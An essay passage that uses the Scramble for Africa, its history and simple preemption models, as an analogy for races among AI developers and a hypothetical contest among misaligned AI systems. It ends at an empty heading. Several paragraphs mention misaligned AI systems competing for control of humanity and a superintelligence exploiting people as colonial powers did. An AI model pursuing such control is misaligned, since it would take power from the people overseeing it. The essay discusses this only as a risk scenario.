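# The Scramble for Africa as an analogy for races among AI developers and AI systems

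## The partition of Africa and the AI races it is compared with

In the Scramble for Africa, seven European powers (Belgium, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Portugal and Spain) divided most of the continent among themselves between about 1880 and 1914. In the 1870s Europeans controlled roughly a tenth of the continent, nearly all of it near the coast. By 1914 only Ethiopia and Liberia remained outside European rule. European governments claimed much of this land before they knew what it was worth, often because another government seemed about to claim it.

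That last feature is relevant to artificial intelligence. A few companies are competing to build the most capable AI systems, the United States and China are also competing over AI, and a common argument against slowing down is that someone else would take the lead. Some forecasters also consider a later contest among AI systems with their own goals. The Scramble is a possible precedent for both. Whether it is a good one depends on what caused it, which historians have debated for more than a century.

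### From coastal footholds to partition

By 1880 Europeans had long been present in Africa but controlled little of it. Portugal held Angola and Mozambique, Britain held the Cape Colony and France held Algeria. Elsewhere Europeans mostly stayed at trading posts on the coast, partly because malaria and other diseases killed many who went inland. African states governed much of the interior: the Sokoto Caliphate in what is now northern Nigeria, Buganda beside Lake Victoria, Rwanda, Ethiopia and many others. The partition then went roughly as follows.

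| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1881 | France occupies Tunisia. |
| 1882 | Britain occupies Egypt, until then an autonomous state under nominal Ottoman authority. |
| 1884–85 | Germany, which had no African colonies, declares protectorates over Togoland, Cameroon and South West Africa, and then over part of East Africa. |
| November 1884 – February 1885 | The Berlin Conference agrees rules for new claims. No African state attends. |
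| 1885 | Leopold II of Belgium wins recognition for the Congo Free State, which he rules as a personal possession. |
| 1890 | Britain and Germany settle the boundary between their spheres in East Africa. |
| 1896 | Ethiopia defeats an Italian army at Adwa and keeps its independence. |
| 1898 | British and French forces meet at Fashoda on the upper Nile, and France withdraws. |
| 1911–12 | Italy takes Tripolitania and Cyrenaica from the Ottoman Empire, and France makes most of Morocco a protectorate. |

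European states had claimed nearly 90 per cent of African territory by 1900, according to *Digital Colonialism* (Coleman, 2019). Many of these claims existed on paper, in a treaty or on a map, with little or no presence on the ground, and turning them into colonies usually took force. Germany declared a protectorate over South West Africa in 1884, and twenty years later it was fighting a war there that killed most of the Herero people.

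Pairs of governments drew most of Africa's borders in separate treaties over the two decades after the Berlin Conference. The conference itself set rules for new claims on the coast and for trade on the Congo and the Niger, although Coleman, like many popular accounts, says the powers carved up the continent there. The division came from a long series of moves and responses rather than a single bargain. France's occupation of Tunisia may have helped push Italy into its alliance with Germany and Austria-Hungary a year later. On the Congo, Pierre Savorgnan de Brazza was exploring for France while Henry Morton Stanley was exploring for Leopold, who had earlier tried to recruit Brazza. Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, disliked colonies but gave in to popular and elite pressure for them in the 1880s.

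Private companies took much of the territory under charters, which were state licences to trade, make treaties and govern overseas. Coleman names four large chartered companies: the British South Africa Company, the Imperial British East Africa Company, the Royal Niger Company and the German East Africa Company. A charter let a company build forts, run a police force and levy duties and taxes. Shareholders bore most of the expense, which suited governments that wanted territory without asking a parliament to pay for it. Coleman cites the legal scholar Janet McLean, who estimates that chartered companies made more than 75 per cent of Britain's acquisitions south of the Sahara. The companies were worse at governing territory than at acquiring it. Germany took over from its East Africa company in 1891, after a revolt along the coast, and by 1900 Britain had replaced both the East Africa company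 and the Niger company with its own officials.

### The two AI contests

The developers' race is already under way among frontier developers (companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day) and the states that support them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Ferguson (2026) counted around five such companies in June 2026, but allowed that there might be as few as two or as many as a dozen. He treats the rivalry between the United States and China as a separate race.

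In practice, companies and states are hard to separate. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports on games that simulate competition over AI. Some games produced a race strictly between companies, but in most, states raced by proxy, through funding, procurement or partnerships with companies. In a large minority, states competed directly, which often required nationalising the companies first because they were ahead in research. These results reflect only what the designers and players found plausible. Still, racing by proxy has a clear counterpart in the 1880s, when Bismarck used private firms to set up small colonial operations.

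The prizes are harder to compare. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the case for racing is undermined by the belief that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, would give a state a decisive military advantage. If the prize is that large, a race for it raises the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of the AI, and winning could still undermine liberal democracy at home. African colonies brought bases, markets and prestige, but nobody expected Togoland to give Germany command of Europe, and a power that missed one colony could bargain for another.

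The contest among AI systems is hypothetical. It would involve several misaligned AI systems, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, and each would have to reckon with the others as well as with people. The AI Futures Project describes one version in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a scenario that builds on the group's earlier *AI 2027*. It keeps the earlier timeline, although 2027 was only the team's single most likely year for superhuman AI, and its median forecast was later. The team expects many of the same dynamics if the events happen in 2030 or 2035, because the story depends more on how fast capabilities rise once the takeoff begins than on when it begins. The scenario illustrates what people who worry about such a contest have in mind, but it is not evidence that one will occur.

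In a race among AI developers, companies and governments correspond to the European powers, but it is not obvious who or what corresponds to Africa. If AI systems competed with one another for control, humanity might be in Africa's position.

### Who has made the comparison

Few writers have compared the Scramble to a race among AI developers or among AI systems. The economist James Miller discussed it in a January 2026 essay that pairs thirteen ways superintelligence could go wrong with historical precedents. In his section on power asymmetry, he writes that European states negotiated among themselves over African territory and extracted labour and resources for their own ends, and that a misaligned superintelligence would stand in the same relation to the whole biosphere. His comparison is about the relation between the strong and the weak. It replaces seven powers with one AI and so leaves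 out their rivalry. Pizarro's conquest of the Inca Empire, which he also discusses, would make the point about as well. Miller uses other cases to discuss racing, such as doping in sport and overfishing.

Ferguson writes about racing but does not mention the Scramble. He compares the contest between the United States and China with the nuclear arms race of the late 1950s and early 1960s, and the contest between AI companies with the fight among Mafia families over the narcotics trade in the same years. He argues for arms control between the superpowers, and the nuclear case suits that argument because negotiation eventually stabilized the arms race. The Scramble would suit it less well because the European powers' constant negotiations were mostly about how to divide the continent.

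The phrase "digital scramble for Africa" is more common, but it refers to competition among foreign technology companies for African data and markets. Coleman defines digital colonialism as a modern version of the Scramble, in which large technology companies extract, analyse and own user data while the people who supply it get little in return. Chinganga, in *Centering Africans in the Digital Scramble for Africa*, links the demand for data to the companies' wish for more accurate machine-learning systems, and a column in Business Report (2026) calls the process "Scramble 2.0". The complaint in this literature is that outsiders are again extracting something from Africa, this time data, under weak data-protection law. Coleman even counts a lack of competition among the companies as part of the problem, which is close to the opposite of a race.

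*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares AI companies that contract with governments to produce "sovereign AI" to the American and European oil companies that held concessions in the Middle East before nationalisation. Again, the comparison is mainly about the terms between a company and its host, and less about rivalry among the companies.

### Testing an analogy

A list of likenesses between the Scramble and AI races proves little, since any two contests have something in common. The philosopher Mary Hesse, who wrote about analogies in science in the 1960s, took a more careful approach. She sorted the features of the familiar case into a positive analogy (what the new case shares), a negative analogy (what it lacks) and a neutral analogy (what nobody has checked yet). Her standard example compares the molecules of a gas with billiard balls. Both move and collide, but only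 the balls have a colour. This difference doesn't weaken the analogy, because colour doesn't affect how the balls bounce.

So a shared feature supports a prediction, and a missing one weakens it, only if that feature helped produce the outcome in the known case. In *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010), Paul Bartha therefore requires anyone arguing from an analogy to explain how the features of the known case produced its result, and then to check that the new case lacks nothing essential to that explanation.

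Frontier developers resemble the chartered companies in that they are private firms, some with state support, but this likeness predicts less than it seems to. The chartered companies mattered to the partition because their charters gave them authority to govern territory and, often, to keep competitors out of it. No frontier developer holds a licence of that kind.

Bartha's requirement is awkward for the Scramble, because it asks for an agreed account of what produced the partition.

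### What caused the partition

Phimister observes in *Unscrambling the scramble* that studies of the Scramble agree on very little beyond its breadth and complexity, and quotes the historians Peter Cain and Tony Hopkins as saying that more knowledge has brought "less, and not more, coherence". None of the main theories of the Scramble was about AI, so their implications for AI are inferences. The theories differ on how much rivalry contributed to the Scramble, which is the question that matters most for the analogy.

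William Langer, an American diplomatic historian writing in the 1930s, gave rivalry a large role. He described much of the period's expansion as "preclusive", meaning that governments took territory to keep others out of it. Their claims were preemptive: they made them earlier than the territory's own value would justify because a rival might get there first. On this view, the analogy holds up well. Without rivals, governments would not have made many of these claims, and by the same reasoning a developer without competitors would build some of its systems later or not at all.

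In *The Partition of Africa*, Robinson and Gallagher set out to generalise the thesis of their 1961 book *Africa and the Victorians*, which argued that British ministers cared less about African land than about the sea routes to India. Shillington (2019), in *The 'Scramble for Africa'*, explains that free trade had given Britain a kind of informal empire in Africa without the expense of governing it, and that Britain, as the leading industrial and naval power, had every reason to preserve this arrangement. In Robinson and Gallagher's account, crises within Africa ended it, above all a nationalist movement in Egypt that seemed to threaten the Suez Canal. Britain occupied Egypt, and France, which had shared influence there, looked for compensation in West Africa.

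In this account, rivalry became important after the crisis. If AI followed the same pattern, an event that none of the racers had planned could abruptly end a long period of tolerable competition, and an observer would learn more from watching for such events than from measuring the intensity of the competition. However, later historians, including John Darwin and Jonas Gjersø, have challenged the claim that worry over Egypt and the Suez Canal drove Britain into East Africa.

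Other explanations are economic. J. A. Hobson argued in 1902 that unequal incomes left the rich with more savings than they could profitably invest at home, and that financiers pushed governments to open outlets for investment abroad. Lenin, writing during the First World War, attributed the division of the world to monopoly capitalism. Both theories have difficulty explaining the partition of Africa, because Europeans invested rather little in the continent outside the area that became South Africa.

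The difficulty may come from a misreading of these theories. A survey in the *Nordic Journal of African Studies*, also called *The Partition of Africa*, cautions against using the partition to test theories that were never meant to explain it. According to the historian Norman Etherington, Hobson pointed to colonial officials, soldiers, arms dealers and local traders when he discussed tropical Africa, and applied his theory of surplus capital to other places. *The Imperialist Partition of Africa* (Rodney 1970) defends Lenin's explanation but grants that Lenin rarely mentioned Africa, so readers have to infer what he would have said about it.

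The capital theory may fit AI better than it fits Africa. Ferguson supposes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle will spend between $4 trillion and $9 trillion on capital projects over five years, and estimates that a 10 per cent return on the higher figure would require about $900 billion of profit a year. If money on that scale drives the race, a truce between two competitors would leave most of the pressure to keep racing in place, because investors would still want their return.

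Cain and Hopkins offer a narrower, financial explanation, centred on the City of London and the bankers and landed families who moved in the same circles as ministers. Britain acted firmly where those interests were large, as with Egypt's debts and South Africa's gold, and with less conviction in most of tropical Africa. Their theory explains British behaviour but little of Portugal's or Germany's. Its main lesson for AI is that participants in a race may not all want the same thing. A company that needs revenue and a government that fears a military rival may both hurry, but they would respond to quite different assurances.

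Hans-Ulrich Wehler argued that Bismarck's colonial policy of the 1880s was "social imperialism", a way to divert attention from conflict within Germany and hold a divided society together. A government with that motive benefits from having foreign rivals and would not ease off if they held back. There are hints of this in the politics of AI. Ferguson describes Leading the Future, a political fund supported by OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, which opposes AI rules partly by arguing that they would let China gain superiority. The fund's backers may well believe this, but the argument is also useful to companies that don't want the rules, and it would remain useful to them even if China slowed down.

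In *The Tools of Empire* (1981), Daniel Headrick explained how Europeans became able to conquer the interior. Quinine kept more of them alive, steamers took them up the rivers, the telegraph connected them to their capitals, and breech-loading rifles and machine guns let small forces defeat large ones. These technologies made conquest cheaper for every European power at once. If falling cost is the main explanation for the partition, some power would probably have taken most of Africa eventually, even without rivals. The same would apply to AI, because better chips and training methods put capable systems within reach of more organisations, and removing one competitor would delay those systems only a little.

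The dates count somewhat against the strong version of Headrick's explanation. Quinine and river steamers were in use on the Niger in the 1850s, and no scramble followed for a quarter of a century. Then France, Britain and Germany all moved to claim territory within four years. However, the most effective guns arrived only in the 1870s and 1880s, so the timing alone doesn't refute the explanation.

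British India is a useful check on Langer. The East India Company began its conquest with Bengal in 1757 and finished with the Punjab in 1849, long after France had stopped being a serious competitor in India. So a European power could take a subcontinent without racing several others for it. But the conquest took about ninety years, while the partition of Africa, a much larger area, took about thirty. Better weapons and medicine account for some of that difference, though nobody can say exactly how much.

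Cheap military force and local crises probably explain much of the conquest, and rivalry probably explains its timing and borders better than it explains why the conquest happened. If the same is true of AI, competition is a strong reason to expect powerful systems sooner and under different control, but a much weaker reason to think that nobody would build them without competition.

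## Claiming before a rival does

A government with no rivals for a territory can put off claiming it while explorers learn whether the land is worth having, and it doesn't have to pay for a garrison in the meantime. Once there is a rival, waiting is risky because the rival may take the territory before anyone knows its value. If a claim requires only a treaty and a flag, a government may take land it would otherwise have left alone. European powers did this on the Congo in the early 1880s and again in Katanga ten years later.

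### Brazza's treaty with Makoko

In September 1880 Brazza signed a treaty on France's behalf with Iloo I, the Makoko, or king, of the Teke people. It placed the king's lands under French protection and opened the way to a French post at Stanley Pool, a wide stretch of the Congo above the rapids. From the Pool, steamers could travel more than a thousand kilometres upstream. The king wanted trade and hoped to weaken his rivals. Brazza had no authority to annex anything, and he left only a Senegalese sergeant and a few men to hold the site. When Stanley arrived for Leopold in 1881, he found the French flag there and built his own station on the opposite bank.

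The French government took no official action on the treaty for two years, then moved quickly in November 1882. According to Hansard, the record of debates in the British Parliament, a member asked on 20 November what Britain had told France about Brazza's "alleged treaties". The next day, the junior foreign minister, Sir Charles Dilke, confirmed that the French Chamber had voted to treat ratification as urgent. France ratified the treaty by the end of the month.

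Britain had long refused to recognise Portugal's claim to the mouth of the Congo, largely because of the slave trade in Portuguese possessions, but it reconsidered within weeks. Portugal had approached both Britain and France early in November. According to *Europe and Africa*, the French replied that Brazza's next expedition was merely scientific. On 15 December the British foreign secretary, Lord Granville, proposed terms on which Britain would accept Portugal's boundaries. *The Founding of the Congo Independent State* explains that Britain could hardly take the territory itself, but Portugal had a claim, professed to favour free trade and was weak enough for Britain to hold it to that policy.

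*Britain and the Association Internationale du Congo, January 1884* (Swanepoel, 2025) describes a Britain that had no territorial ambitions on the lower Congo but strongly feared French trade barriers. Britain therefore backed Portugal's claim to block France's. The two governments signed a treaty in February 1884, with a 10 per cent tariff on imports and a joint commission to regulate shipping. British merchants disliked the treaty, France and Germany opposed it, and Leopold worked against it. Neither side ratified it, and the quarrel led to the Berlin Conference.

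Leopold's claim to the Congo was also defensive. According to Konczacki's *William G. Stairs and the Occupation of Katanga*, he feared that commercial control alone would not keep other powers out, so he set up the Association Internationale du Congo in 1882 and sought other governments' recognition for it. Granville believed that Stanley's treaties with Congo chiefs were meant only to protect trade from Brazza, but one of Granville's officials, Sir Thomas Lister, read the wording and thought it conveyed "strict monopoly". Other governments can have trouble telling a treaty meant to keep a rival out from one meant to seize a monopoly, which gives them reason to respond to both in the same way.

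In this sequence, Britain's actions fit a preemptive motive better than France's do. Some historians attribute France's ratification vote to public anger over Britain's occupation of Egypt that September. Others find that French policy on the West African coast in 1882–83 continued a policy ministers had adopted three years earlier. Either could explain the vote even if France did not fear losing the Congo. The historian John MacKenzie, whom Swanepoel quotes, described the Scramble as a reaction more to feared events than to actual ones. Britain's sudden regard for Portugal's rights is hard to explain except as a reaction of this kind.

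### The race for Katanga

In 1890 Katanga, now the copper-mining south-east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, lay within the vague southern frontier of Leopold's Congo Free State, but his agents had no treaties with Katanga's rulers. The most powerful ruler, Msiri, governed from Bunkeya and had signed nothing with any European power. Some people in Britain argued that Katanga was therefore open to anyone who could occupy it. The region was said to be rich in copper and perhaps gold. George Cawston, a director of Cecil Rhodes's British South Africa Company, told Rhodes that he was "very keen on securing this country".

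The company sponsored two expeditions in 1890. Joseph Thomson never reached Bunkeya. Alfred Sharpe got there in November, but Msiri refused to sign. Paul Le Marinel and Alexandre Delcommune then tried for Leopold's side. Le Marinel established a station near the capital, but neither man persuaded Msiri to accept the Free State's flag.

In March 1891 a new Compagnie du Katanga took over the occupation of Katanga. It was modelled on the British chartered companies and had a capital of three million francs. Konczacki reports that the Belgians brought in British investors, hoping they would not press for a British occupation. Those investors proposed Captain William Stairs, a Canadian officer in the British army, to lead an expedition. He had turned down a similar offer from Cawston the year before.

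Stairs left the East African coast in July 1891 with more than 300 men and orders to take Katanga whether or not Msiri agreed. If the British company already had a treaty, however, he was to stop and wait for instructions. If he got a treaty first and the British arrived afterwards, he was to make them withdraw, by force if necessary.

By November Msiri had grown more worried about the Free State and wrote to Sharpe, apparently to ask for protection. Stairs intercepted the letter. He reached Bunkeya on 14 December, and when two audiences produced no agreement, he announced that he would raise the flag anyway. Msiri left for a nearby village. Stairs sent men to bring him back, and in the fight that followed, Stairs's second in command, Omer Bodson, shot Msiri dead and was fatally wounded himself. On 30 December local chiefs signed a treaty with the Free State.

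The day before, Stairs had heard a rumour that Thomson was approaching with a new British expedition, and he prepared to resist him. After an anxious week, the caravan turned out to have Arab leaders and no connection to Thomson, whom the British government had quietly ordered not to go. The government had no serious interest in Katanga, but Rhodes's company plainly did, so Leopold had some reason to worry at the start. Stairs had no way of knowing that the danger had largely passed by the time he was ready to fight for Katanga.

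The Free State hurried to take Katanga but did little to develop it in the years after Jules Cornet, a geologist with the relief expedition, found rich copper deposits at Kambove in 1892. Investors did not found the mining company Union Minière du Haut Katanga until 1906, and further progress then had to wait for a railway. The Free State had claimed Katanga about fifteen years before anyone could exploit it. Africans bore most of the human losses in making the claim. Of the roughly 400 Africans on Stairs's expedition, fewer than half returned to Zanzibar, and most of the others had died.

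### "Pegging out claims"

Lord Rosebery, then foreign secretary, defended this kind of claim in a speech at the Royal Colonial Institute in March 1893. Lugard, in *The Rise of Our East African Empire*, quotes him as saying that Britain was "pegging out claims" for the future and had to consider what it would want later rather than what it wanted now. The phrase comes from mining, where a prospector marks out a plot before knowing what is in it. Rosebery knew that such claims rested on little information. According to The Spectator, he said that he had twenty frontier questions in progress, and that when proper charts arrived, the disputed places were usually not on them.

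Lugard wanted the government to guarantee the capital for an East African railway, so he had a reason to stress urgency. He argued that Britain would go backward if it left new fields for other nations to develop, and that the opportunity would never recur. But his own figures show how expensive a claim could become. Italy was spending at least £400,000 a year on its Abyssinian protectorate, and Germany had spent more than a million pounds in East Africa. A minister who counted only the cost of the treaty would have claimed too much. The Spectator made the related point that under Australian miners' law, a prospector who didn't work his claim could lose it to somebody else.

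### When claiming early pays

Rosebery's reasoning can be put as a condition. Let W be the value of claiming later if the territory is still free, N the value of claiming now, L the loss from being shut out, and q the chance that a rival claims first. W is larger than N because a power that waits can learn more and pay later.

A power that waits gets W with probability 1 − q and loses L with probability q. On average, waiting is worth

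(1 − q)W − qL.

Claiming now is better when N is larger than this, which happens when

q > (W − N)/(W + L).

Suppose W = 12, N = 4 and L = 0. The threshold is 8/12, or 2/3. If the power thinks there is an even chance of losing the territory, waiting is worth 6, so the power should wait. If it thinks the chance is three in four, waiting is worth only 3, so it should claim at once. A positive L would lower the threshold.

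The decision to claim early depends heavily on the resources a claim requires. If a treaty can replace a garrison, N might rise from 4 to 9, and the threshold would fall from 2/3 to 1/4. Claiming early would then make sense even if a rival were fairly unlikely to appear. This calculation assumes that the claim will hold, and paper claims did not always hold.

q is also only an estimate of what somebody else will do. When two powers make such estimates about each other, the estimates can become self-fulfilling. For example, a region might have room for both powers. If both wait, they can later divide it in an orderly way and each gets 12. A power that claims now gets 4, whatever the other does, and a power that waits while the other claims gets nothing. Each cell below lists power A's result first.

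| | B waits | B claims now |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 12, 12 | 0, 4 |
| A claims now | 4, 0 | 4, 4 |

If A expects B to wait, A does best by waiting too. If A thinks it more than two-thirds likely that B will claim, A should claim. B reasons the same way, so if each expects the other to claim, both do, and each ends up with 4 instead of the 12 it would have had if both had waited. Neither has miscalculated, and each side's claim will make the other's suspicion look justified.

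Fudenberg and Tirole's *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (1985) studies a richer version in which firms choose when to act. Two firms can adopt a technology that becomes cheaper over time. The firm that adopts first pays more, but it earns extra profit until the other follows. If leading is worth more than following, each firm wants to adopt just before the other. This competition moves the first adoption earlier until leading is worth no more than following. The equalisation holds for two firms but need not hold for more.

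Fudenberg and Tirole also find that both firms can adopt late in equilibrium if the gain from preemption is small enough. This matches the top left cell of the table, where a power gets 12 if both wait but only 4 if it moves alone. Reassurance can work in that situation, because each side prefers to wait if the other does. But if moving alone were worth 15, each would move even if it were certain the other would wait. Reassurance would then be useless, and only a change in the payoffs, such as a penalty for moving first, would stop them.

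### Early releases and advance purchases

The parallels with AI companies are again inferences. The clearest is OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Kevin Roose reported in the New York Times in February 2023 that some OpenAI executives had worried that rivals would release chatbots before the company's next model, GPT-4, was ready. They had staff update an older, unreleased chatbot and release it within about two weeks. They also wanted feedback from users.

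The Atlantic later reported that OpenAI's leaders had heard rumours about a chatbot at Anthropic. Anthropic did have one. By its own account, it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research rather than release it. The episode may therefore resemble that of Stairs and Thomson, with one side hurrying to beat a rival that was holding back. But Anthropic's account is flattering to itself, and nobody knows how long it would have waited if ChatGPT had not appeared.

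Google's response to ChatGPT is a better example of the harm haste can do than the release of ChatGPT itself, which was such an immediate success that OpenAI hardly needed a rival to justify it. Google had kept its own conversational models from the general public, partly out of concern for its reputation. In February 2023 it announced a chatbot called Bard, with promotional material that contained a factual error about a space telescope. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

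Companies also claim the inputs to AI well before they need them. In November 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the company's commitments for computing infrastructure at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. He expected its annualised revenue to pass $20 billion by the end of that year. The month before, Samsung and SK Hynix had signed letters of intent to supply OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project, with a target of up to 900,000 memory wafers a month, or about 40 per cent of world output by press estimates. In January 2026 Meta announced nuclear power agreements covering up to 6.6 gigawatts by 2035, some of it from reactors not yet built. Companies can reserve power even more cheaply by applying for grid connections.

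A large advance order isn't necessarily preemptive, since a company with no competitors would also order early if it expected demand to grow and factories to be slow. Altman gave roughly that reason, saying he thought having too little computing power was a more likely and more serious risk than having too much. Mark Zuckerberg came closer to Rosebery when he said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that moving too slowly was a greater risk for Meta. Whatever the motive, memory chips that go to one buyer aren't available to others that year.

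Bidding for researchers follows the same pattern. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, a data company, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new superintelligence group. Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A month later OpenAI's planned purchase of the coding start-up Windsurf fell through, and Google promptly hired Windsurf's chief executive and several colleagues in a deal worth about $2.4 billion. These claims are not very secure. A few researchers left Meta's new group within weeks of joining, and some went back to OpenAI.

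### Land is exclusive and capability is not

The comparison fails at a more basic point. Once Leopold held Katanga, the British South Africa Company could not have it. A company that trains a model to write good software does not stop others from doing the same. It may even help them by proving that it can be done, and rivals can then hire its staff, read its papers or train on its model's outputs.

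Leads at the frontier have been short. Epoch AI's data insight on GPT-4's lead (2026) gives a median of about seven weeks at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, May 2026) measures how fast capability reaches open models, whose weights anyone can download. Both figures may understate the real lags, because companies may have stronger models that they have not released, and a model can match another on tests while being less useful at work. But even if the real lags were several times longer, they would be far shorter than Belgium's hold on Katanga, which lasted until 1960.

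The condition changes if a developer that comes second can still gain F, so that waiting is worth (1 − q)W + qF. If F is at least as large as N, no value of q justifies moving early. With W = 12, N = 4 and F = 5, even a developer that is certain of being beaten should wait, because coming second with a better product is worth more than coming first with a hasty one. Anthropic's history gives this some support. The company let OpenAI go first, released Claude in March 2023 and still became one of the leading developers.

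Chips, electricity, experienced staff and customers are scarcer, and more like land in that a company can gain by claiming them before its rivals. A company that signs a power contract for a data centre can leave a competitor without power in that place for years. Customers who have built their work around one company's model may be slow to switch, although many can use several. But unlike territory such as Katanga, the supply of chips and electricity can grow as manufacturers build more memory factories and utilities build more power stations. A company that is short of chips today loses time, and perhaps a good deal of money, but it can still compete later. The case for preemption in AI is therefore strongest for securing inputs early, and much weaker for releasing a model before it is ready.

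Short leads do not make a race calm, however. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, find that even a very small lead may end the contest if firms that are behind can't leapfrog the leader, but that competition may stay vigorous if they can. Frontier AI looks like the second case, since a new leader appears every couple of months. The partition of Africa slowed as unclaimed land ran out, but there is no obvious point at which AI developers would run out of capabilities to race for.

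The main reply is that this could change if AI systems did most of the work of improving AI. The leader's models would then speed up its own research, and its lead might grow instead of shrinking. If the leader also kept its best models private, rivals would have less to copy. A few weeks' head start could become a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Capability would then behave more like land, and F would fall towards zero or below.

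A lead would become permanent only if the leader's research sped up faster than its methods leaked out and a shortage of chips didn't hold it back. Epoch AI's figure for past leads doesn't show whether this is likely, because people directed most of the research in the years it covers. But a developer that sees even a modest chance that the next lead will be permanent has a reason to hurry, despite the seven-week leads of the past.

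## Fear of being shut out

When a rival takes a territory, a government's merchants who already trade there may lose business, because the new ruler can tax their goods, favour its own merchants or give one company a monopoly. In the 1880s this worry led governments with little wish to govern African land to claim it anyway, or to help a weaker state claim it. OpenAI's founders had a similar worry about Google.

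### Tariffs that moved with the flag

In the early 1880s the lower Congo had no customs house. European merchants paid African rulers an annual tribute and otherwise traded freely. Jacob Bright, a Member of Parliament for Manchester, set out the merchants' fears in a Commons speech in April 1883, recorded in Hansard. He said their trade had grown from almost nothing to about £2 million a year in three decades, and that Portugal would ruin it. Portugal's official duties in Mozambique were 10 per cent, but he put the real rate on some of the most important goods at 25 to 35 per cent. In Angola, he said, one firm had controlled shipping on the Quanza river for eighteen years and charged as much for a trip of up to 200 miles as it cost to ship goods from the Congo to Liverpool. He also said that badly paid officials demanded a fee at every stage.

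Bright was speaking for exporters, and ministers disputed his figures. A year later, also according to Hansard, Lord Edmond Fitzmaurice said for the Foreign Office that duties on textiles in Mozambique were believed to be about 10 per cent after all. The Anglo-Portuguese treaty of February 1884, in which Britain backed Portugal to keep France off the lower river, partly met the merchants' concerns. *The Founding of the Congo Independent State* reports that Portugal could not raise duties on the Congo above the Mozambique tariff of 1877 for ten years, and could change them after that only by consent. But the merchants were also complaining about fines, fees and internal taxes, which a limit on duties would not cover.

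British exporters had already met a French tariff in Senegal. In 1877 France put an extra duty of 10 per cent on foreign "guinea", a blue cotton cloth that traders there also used as money. When Manchester protested, French officials replied that the free-trade treaties with Britain covered no French colony except Algeria. *The Protectionist Revival in French Colonial Trade* (Newbury, 1968) traces the duty largely to budget problems. Paris had withdrawn its subsidy to Senegal in 1873, and it wanted to help the cotton mills of French India without funding them directly. The merchants of Bordeaux and Marseilles, who bought the cheaper foreign cloth, opposed the duty too.

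The motive made little difference to an exporter in Manchester. The governors of Senegal were also planning to collect duties at more posts along the coast, so each new French post might become a customs post. A merchant who wanted to avoid French tariffs in a territory had to keep France from claiming it, and the surest way to do that was to persuade his own government, or a friendlier one, to claim it first.

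### The closing gate

Historians call the German fear of being shut out *Torschlusspanik*, panic at the closing of the gate. *Pressure groups, motivations, attitudes* (Conrad, 2014) quotes Bismarck ruling out colonies as late as 1881. According to Lahmann's *The Evolution of German Colonial Administration 1884-1919*, Bismarck had always wanted to protect German trade overseas, but saw no reason to risk a quarrel with Britain while nobody seriously threatened that trade.

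By 1883 merchants were telling Bismarck that other powers were shutting German trade out. France had passed a new general tariff in 1881, two years after Germany put up its own, and Britain and France were settling boundaries in West Africa between themselves. In July 1883 the Hamburg Chamber of Commerce asked for a German trading colony on the coast of Cameroon. The Anglo-Portuguese treaty then alarmed merchants all over Germany, and *Europe and Africa* reports that about twenty chambers of commerce appealed to Bismarck against it. The Woermann shipping line of Hamburg ran a monthly service to the Congo and had sold more than 2,400 tons of liquor there in fifteen months.

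In July 1884 the envoy Gustav Nachtigal raised the German flag at Douala, in Cameroon. Edward Hewett, a British consul, arrived five days later with orders to make treaties there. The British government had sent him mainly because it feared that France would take the coast.

It is less clear how much the fear of being shut out mattered to Bismarck himself. Baumgart, in *German Imperialism in Historical Perspective*, allows that rivals' protectionism may have played a part but gives more weight to domestic politics. The heir to the throne was friendly to Britain and to the German liberals, and a colonial quarrel with Britain would embarrass both him and the liberals. It would also help in the elections of autumn 1884. Bismarck reportedly told a minister, "All this colonial business is a fraud, but we need it for the elections." If Baumgart is right, the fear still influenced policy even if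 Bismarck didn't share it, because a colonial policy could win votes only if enough Germans wanted one.

### The free-trade zone on the Congo

Leopold exploited this fear better than anyone. In April 1884 the United States recognised the flag of his Association Internationale du Congo in return for a promise of free trade. Swanepoel points out that Leopold's agents were already signing exclusive treaties with Congo chiefs that contradicted this promise. France recognised the flag the next day in exchange for the right of first refusal if the Association ever had to sell its territory. The other powers expected the Association to fail soon, which would let France take over the Congo and impose its tariffs there. Britain, Germany and Portugal therefore had a reason to keep Leopold's venture going. Britain resented the bargain but recognised the flag that December.

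The powers tried to remove the fear of being shut out in the *General Act of the Berlin Conference on West Africa*, which they signed in February 1885. It created a free-trade zone that covered the Congo basin and stretched east to the Indian Ocean. Goods could enter free of import duty for at least twenty years. Governments could charge traders only to cover spending that benefited trade, and had to charge foreigners and their own subjects equally. No power ruling in the zone could grant a monopoly or any other commercial favour.

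These terms were generous, but the means of enforcing them were weak. The Act provided for an international commission on which every signatory could have a delegate, but the signatories never set it up. It would have supervised the free-trade rules only where no power was sovereign, and so not where a ruler might want to break them. Elsewhere, governments in a dispute could have agreed to ask for its good offices.

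In July 1885 Leopold's new Congo Free State declared all "vacant" land state property. From 1891 he treated the rubber and ivory on that land as the state's too, and his officials forbade Africans to sell them to anyone else. He kept a large area for the state and gave much of the rest to concession companies, several of which the state partly owned. Even Belgian trading companies protested. His defenders replied that trade was still free because anyone could come to the Congo and buy, but almost everything worth buying now belonged to the state or its concessionaires. In 1890 the powers also let him charge import duties of up to 10 per cent, officially to help pay for suppressing the slave trade.

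Britain complained to the other signatories in 1903, after the state's agents had used terrible violence to collect rubber for a decade. Belgium took the colony from Leopold in 1908. The merchants had rightly feared a monopoly but misjudged who would create it. They had helped defeat a treaty under which they would have paid Portugal about 10 per cent, and many had supported Leopold as the safer choice.

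### What the fear does to the decision

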